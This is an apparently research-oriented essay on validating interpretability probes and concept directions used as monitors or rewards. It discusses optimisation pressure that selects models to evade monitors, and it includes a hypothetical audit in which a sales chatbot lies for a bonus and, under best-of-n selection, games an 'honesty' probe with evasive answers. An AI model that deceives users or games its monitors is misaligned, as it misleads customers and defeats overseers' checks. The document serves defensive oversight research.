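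Nanda also argues that all training optimises some stand-in for the intended objective, so it isn't obvious why training on behaviour should be acceptable but training on activations forbidden. I find this persuasive as a case for research, but less so for deployment. A developer who trains on behaviour can still use probes as an independent check, but loses that check by training on every available probe.

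The case for training on probes and the case for reserving them for monitoring are partly compatible, because a developer can train on one probe and hold back another. The current evidence favours computing the score from a frozen copy of the model, passing no gradient through the live model's activations, and keeping a separate monitor out of the reward. Nobody has shown that this is enough for the largest models. In February 2026, Nanda doubted that leading laboratories would adopt such training soon, because it would mean rebuilding highly optimised software. A reader replied that adding a probe's output to the reward should be fairly simple.

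A monitor can come under optimisation pressure even if it isn't part of the reward. If developers adjust the training and start again whenever the monitor raises an alarm, they are selecting for models that don't trigger it, much as best-of-n sampling selects for high scores.

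## What can interpretability tools check?

A monitor that is not used in training is only worth keeping if it measures what its designers intended. Interpretability tools can test this in several ways, but most of them examine a direction on inputs that people collected. These tools are good at finding confounds in such data but give little information about outputs that a search has optimised.

### Looking at what scores highest

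The simplest check is to score many inputs that weren't used to find the direction, then look at the ones with the highest and lowest scores. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) did this with directions in the activations of image classifiers. The top three pictures of stripes sorted along a "CEO" direction showed pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties sorted along a "model women" direction all showed women.

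Looking at the pictures that score highest along a direction tests whether it sorts ordinary examples correctly, and also reveals a confound if it is visible in the pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that the top pictures for a "car" probe were street scenes with roads and buildings. Another "car" probe, which they trained to match the outlines of cars, favoured shiny metal parts.

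Some confounds don't show up in a probe's highest-scoring pictures. A "building" probe relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly detecting sky there. Most pictures of buildings include sky, so the highest-scoring ones looked fine. The researchers noticed the problem only when they mapped how much each region contributed to the score.

A designer can also create an image that maximises the score by starting from random pixels and following the gradient. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this, they got boats with water and horses with grass, which again suggests that backgrounds affected the probes. They rotated, resized and cropped the image at random after each step to avoid meaningless fine patterns. This makes the images easier to interpret, but it hides whether such patterns can raise the score, which matters if the score is used as a reward. It makes sense to produce images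 both with and without these transformations. Those made with them show which recognisable features raise the score, and those made without them test whether the score still tracks the concept when an optimiser controls every pixel.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to measure how much probes depend on confounds. For each of 148 concepts, they trained an ordinary probe and collected pictures that it wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a new probe with these false positives as its positive examples. The new probes detected their concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, even though none of their training pictures contained the concept. The average cosine similarity between the ordinary and new probes for the same concept was 0.62.

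Some of that overlap would appear even without a confound, because the false positives are pictures that the ordinary probe scored highly. A new probe that separates them from low-scoring pictures will resemble the ordinary one. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, such as a cow with legs like a horse's. The experiment is good evidence that 74% accuracy means little, but weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary probe is confound.

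### Describing CLIP in words

CLIP's image encoder contains attention heads, small units that each contribute a vector to the embedding. The TextSpan algorithm describes a head with phrases from a prepared list. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) explains that each new phrase must account for variation that the earlier ones missed.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), one head's phrases included "Image with a pair of subjects" and "Image with five subjects", so the head probably responds to the number of people. Other lists are harder to summarise, with phrases such as "Urban nostalgia" and "A photo with the letter K". The 2024 work used ChatGPT to name the property that each head's phrases share, which could give a single label to phrases that have little in common.

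SpLiCE describes a whole embedding instead. Bhalla, Oesterling and Srinivas (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write an image's embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few words. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the calculation. If a is the image embedding and the columns of D are the word embeddings, SpLiCE chooses the weights c that minimise

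|a − Dc|² + λ (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The second term removes words that contribute little. Suppose the word embeddings are perpendicular, and an image has dot products of 0.8 with "dog", 0.5 with "beach" and 0.1 with "umbrella". With λ = 0.4, each word's weight is its dot product minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The weights are then 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "beach" and zero for "umbrella".

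For a CLIP reward, a designer could decompose the highest-reward images into words. If "snow" kept appearing for a goal that doesn't mention snow, scenery would be a likely confound. Bhalla and colleagues list finding such accidental correlations as one use of the method. But the method can't reveal a confound that no word in its vocabulary describes. It also returns words for almost any embedding, including that of a meaningless optimised picture, so the designer should check how much of the embedding the words leave unexplained.

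### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors together with a test of whether a network uses them. For each picture of a zebra, the test computes

sensitivity = (gradient of the "zebra" score) · v

which is positive if a tiny push along v would raise the score. The result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, it is 0.8. This is a miniature version of adding the direction, so it checks whether the direction affects the output, but not whether a larger push would produce the concept.

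Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time, and check whether the average result differs significantly from 0.5. This guards against vectors that depend on a particular random sample, but not against confounds in the concept examples, which are the same every time. With so many runs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, an average of 0.52 is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5.

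In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of moving along a concept's direction can change with the layer. In one network, moving along a "cross" direction made a class more likely at one layer and less likely at another, although the classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer. Such complete disagreement occurred in only 2% to 6% of the combinations of concept and class they tested.

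Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic images in which they controlled how concepts occurred together. When only triangles could be red, the vector for red appeared to support the class "striped triangles", even though colour is irrelevant to that class. They attribute this to the vector mixing red with triangle. They doubt that the network used colour, because it recognised every striped triangle in the test set. But a network could treat redness as extra evidence of a triangle and still recognise triangles in other colours. Showing the network a red striped square would be a better test.

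Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that the vector can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. In Nicolson and colleagues' work on skin cancer, classifiers that used the network's activations to detect medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60% to 75% accurate when experts had labelled those images as lacking the concept. Nuisances, such as a ruler in the picture, were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80% to 90%.

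Testing one concept at a time can't show which of several correlated concepts a network uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) evaluates the concepts together and divides up the variation they share, so that it isn't counted twice. This can separate honesty from politeness only if politeness is one of the concepts tested.

Sampling noise is easier to rule out. *From Stories to Features* built vectors for 1,036 concepts from short stories, and in one model the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.94. To test whether such similar vectors really differed, the study split each concept's stories in half and built a vector from each half. In all three models, each concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the noise in its own estimate. Warmth and empathy are therefore distinguishable, but the split would not reveal a confound that runs through all the stories,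 because it would appear in both halves.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation x into features from a large learned dictionary:

f = σ(W x + b)

x ≈ D f + d

The function σ sets most values in f to zero and leaves the rest positive. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. People or language models then describe each feature from the inputs that activate it most. To look for confounds that nobody thought to label, a designer can check which features are active when an input scores high on a concept direction. This check still tests the direction only on the inputs the designer supplies.

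Researchers have applied autoencoders to CLIP, mostly to its image encoder, as in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). But a CLIP reward compares images with text, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the shared space found mostly features that respond only to images or only to text. If the goal sentence and the image share few features, the features can't explain why their cosine similarity is high. *Sparse CLIP* trains CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings, with features that respond to both images and text. Because this creates a new encoder, the features don't explain a reward built on ordinary CLIP.

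A feature's description can also be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The measure uses embedding similarity, so it may miss differences that the embeddings don't capture.

Even an accurately described feature may not control the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect what the model writes. A designer needs the first kind for monitoring and the second for steering.

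### Why steering vectors confuse autoencoders

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that putting a steering vector straight into an autoencoder to read off its parts can be badly misleading. They made a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in a small Gemma model and compared its features with those of a vector of zeros, which contains no information. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors, and the table lists them.

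| Feature | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Feature 4888's activation on the steering vector comes almost entirely from the autoencoder's constant b. Ordinary activations share a default part whatever the text, and its contribution to this feature is strongly negative. The autoencoder learned a constant of about 86 to cancel it. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the default part, and making the vector longer doesn't restore it, so the constant activates the feature with nothing to cancel it.

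Because the autoencoder can't represent negative values, it can also mistake suppressing one feature for adding another. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another (−0.8, 0.6), and the steering vector is (−1, 0), meaning less of the first feature. The vector's dot product is −1 with the first feature and 0.8 with the second. The autoencoder turns the −1 into zero, so the vector appears to add the second feature when it actually suppresses the first. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features like this, with a cosine of −0.82. Suppression is also common. Of the features active on prompts with or without corrigibility, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts without it.

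They suggested decomposing the original activations for the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting the negative result from the positive one. A feature with a value of 2 on the positive prompt and 5 on the negative prompt then has a difference of −3. The inputs are ordinary activations, so this avoids both problems, although errors from the two decompositions can add up.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, later trained a 16-feature autoencoder on the differences themselves. They produced each difference by matching an activation from one set of texts with a similar one from another set and subtracting one from the other. The autoencoder has no constant in its output step. Feature values still can't be negative, but a feature can point towards less of something.

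Researchers split one vector, which contrasted medical answers with general ones, into parts that made the model write about cell signalling, treatments, research findings or diseases. To measure whether a vector had one consistent effect, they had a language model name the main change in each of 128 steered answers, then compared the embeddings of these descriptions. In seven of eight settings, the parts had more consistent effects on average than the whole vector. The comparison favours the parts somewhat, because the researchers had already discarded those with unclear effects.

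Hiramatsu and colleagues correctly named a vector "unsafe" after its data, but one part of the vector made the model describe requests as illegal, which is close to the opposite of the name. When they removed a part like this, the vector's effect came closer to its name at the earlier of two layers and changed little at the later one.

### Causal tests and their controls

Designers can test whether a direction produces a concept by adding it to the model's activations. But any long enough vector disturbs a model, so they should also add random vectors of the same length. If the concept vector were no different from a random one, it would have a 1% chance of producing a larger effect than 99 random vectors.

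Random vectors are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses. Nicolson and colleagues also compared their concept vectors with vectors from classifiers trained on random pictures, which are a stricter control because they lie in directions where activations vary. The strictest control is often a vector for a suspected confound, scaled to the same length as the concept vector.

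Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. For a direction v of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If the behaviour persists after a direction is removed, the model may be producing it in other ways, including through backup components that become active only when something is missing. The concept can also remain in other directions, as gender stereotypes did in the cleaned word vectors. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant.

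Patching replaces part of one activation with the value from another input. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation probably carries the location. To patch only along v from input A to input B, the researcher computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

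This usually keeps the size of the change realistic, because the value along v comes from a real input. But combining that value with the rest of the vector can still give a vector that no real input produces.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always x. The first entry has no effect, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

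Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length one, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, but it doesn't change the third entry, which carries the signal. Instead, it uses the difference between the two inputs in the first entry to change the second entry, which also affects the output.

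The same thing happened in GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands something to the other person. The right next word is "Mary", which the model finds partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers looked for a direction that carries this order in a feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed.

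| What the patch replaced | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The layer's whole activation | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that the layer's output step reads | 13.5% |
| Only the part that the output step ignores | 0% |

Patching the whole activation slightly helped the model, even though the whole activation contains the learned direction. Nearly half the preference disappeared only when the patch combined two parts of the activation: one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but hardly differs between the inputs.

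The table also shows how to check for this illusion. A researcher splits the direction into the part that can affect later computation and the part that can't, then patches each one separately. If patching the first part alone works about as well as patching the whole direction, the illusion is unlikely.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* why patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. They prove that, at least for small changes, the effect of patching the whole activation is the sum of the effects of patching each of its perpendicular parts separately. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others push the output in the opposite direction.

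For example, suppose two inputs differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two entries. Patching the whole difference raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction (0.92, 0.38) moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The extra effect comes from changing the second entry, which is the same for both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.21, so the two effects sum to 1.

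Distributed alignment search usually rewards a larger effect, so it tends to find such directions. In a small Qwen model judging movie reviews, a learned direction in the last activation moved the answer three times as far as replacing that whole activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. The method had over-optimised its original objective, as an agent can over-optimise a reward.

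One result that Makelov and colleagues present as a success is open to some doubt. They trained a direction at a point where GPT-2 carries information about the order of the names, and patching it removed 140.7% of the model's preference for the correct name (anything above 100% reverses the preference). Patching the whole activation there removed 123.6%, so some of the trained direction's effect probably came from the training. A direction they computed from gradients, without training for a large effect, removed 111.5%.

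For a named direction, the practical rule is to report its effect beside the effect of the whole activation at the same layer and position. Researchers still disagree somewhat about what it means when the direction has the larger effect. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to a dormant pathway, but Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute that explanation.

### Models that describe activations

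Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Activation Oracles, one recent kind, answer questions about an activation. Natural Language Autoencoders write a description from which a second model tries to rebuild the activation. Zhao and colleagues warn that successful rebuilding doesn't verify each claim in the description, because the two models might preserve only the gist or develop a private code.

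Verbalisers can invent plausible details. Zhao and colleagues tested several on activations from one-sentence medical summaries, each of which gave a patient's name, age, sex, complaint and one key finding. Three earlier verbalisers invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases and gave the right one in at most 9%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which answers from a reconstruction of the text, usually left the name out. It invented a name in 10% of cases and gave the right one in 3%.

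A description can omit information that the activation contains. The earlier verbalisers gave the patient's sex correctly at least 99% of the time, so the activations contained it. Zhao and colleagues' method scored 96% before its final preference training but 70% afterwards, the same as a model that saw no description. The preference training rewarded other content, and the descriptions lost this detail.

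Verbalisers do better on the general meaning. On harmful requests, the new method identified the intent 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 66% for the others. For a concept direction, it is sensible to have a verbaliser describe the highest-scoring activations and to look for themes that weren't part of the concept. Such themes can suggest a confound, which the designer should then test with new examples. Putting the direction itself into a verbaliser is riskier, for the same reason that autoencoders struggle with steering vectors.

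### An audit of an "honesty" direction

Suppose a designer has an "honesty" direction for a sales chatbot and wants to use it as a reward.

The designer first needs cases where the honest answer is known. Each prompt contains a product's specifications, and a neutral question confirms that the model can read them correctly. A customer then asks about a weakness, and the model earns a bonus if the product sells. An answer that contradicts the specifications is a lie.

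The original direction came from prompts that told the model to be honest or to lie. To separate the confounds, the designer scores several other kinds of answer on a scale where the average truthful answer from those prompts gets 1 and the average lie gets 0.

| Answer | Original direction | Refitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, good news about the product | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest, bad news about the product | 0.5 | 0.9 |
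| Honest mistake on an obscure question | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Lie for the bonus, with no instruction to lie | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The original direction mostly tracked whether the prompt asked for a lie, and partly whether the news was good. The designer refits it on all these groups, varying length and confidence within each. The data also include honest answers that the designer wrote into prompts where the model would normally lie. The model gives these answers a low probability, so they help separate honesty from how likely the model is to give an answer.

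The designer fits the direction by average difference and by logistic regression, each on two halves of the data. Within each method, the directions from the two halves have a cosine above 0.9, but the cosine between the two methods is only 0.6. That gap alone is no cause for alarm, because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. The designer checks which groups of answers each method's direction gets wrong and chooses logistic regression for the reward.

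**Running controls.** The probe is 88% accurate on new prompts, while the best of 99 probes trained on shuffled labels reaches 58%. The designer then steers the model with the average difference, the honesty vector. This lowers the share of customers the model lies to from 40% to 20%, while random vectors of the same length leave it between 37% and 42%. But a vector for caution lowers it to 24%. When the designer removes the caution component from the honesty vector and restores its length, the share is 27%. Caution therefore explains part of the honesty vector's effect, but not all of it. The designer now adds cautious lies to the probe's training data.

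To optimise lightly, the designer takes 300 new prompts, samples several answers to each and keeps the answer with the highest probe score. A different language model, which sees the specifications but not the activations, independently classifies the selected answers. People check a sample of its classifications.

| Samples per prompt | Average probe score | Honest and informative | Evasive | Lie |
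|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 256 | 2.8 | 64% | 33% | 3% |

The probe score is measured in standard deviations above the average. Lies keep getting rarer, so a judge that counted only lies would have approved every row. The drop in good answers from 82% to 78% could be due to chance, but the drop to 64% could not.

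On re-examination, the highest-scoring answers politely change the subject. They contain no lies, so the designer has to decide whether "honesty" was meant to rule them out. If so, the designer needs to add evasive answers to the negative examples and refit the direction. If not, the direction measures what the designer intended, and the reward needs a separate term for answering the question. Either way, the next test should use new prompts, because the designer will have adjusted the system in response to the old ones.

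If the repaired reward passes at 256 samples, the designer starts a short reinforcement learning run in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. The judge examines the top-scoring answers at regular intervals, and the designer keeps a second probe out of the reward. Longer runs follow. No smaller test can replace full-scale training, so the last stage of the audit is the training run itself, with the same checks and a rule for stopping.

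If the judge finds no failures among 300 top-scoring answers, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. This estimate applies only to similar prompts at the same optimisation pressure, and it assumes that the judge recognises failures.

A test that takes 256 samples for each of 300 prompts provides much less information about greater optimization pressure, because it examines only 76,800 answers. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 answers has a 46% chance of not appearing among them. In a training run that samples a million answers, the same flaw would appear about ten times, and training could reinforce it each time.
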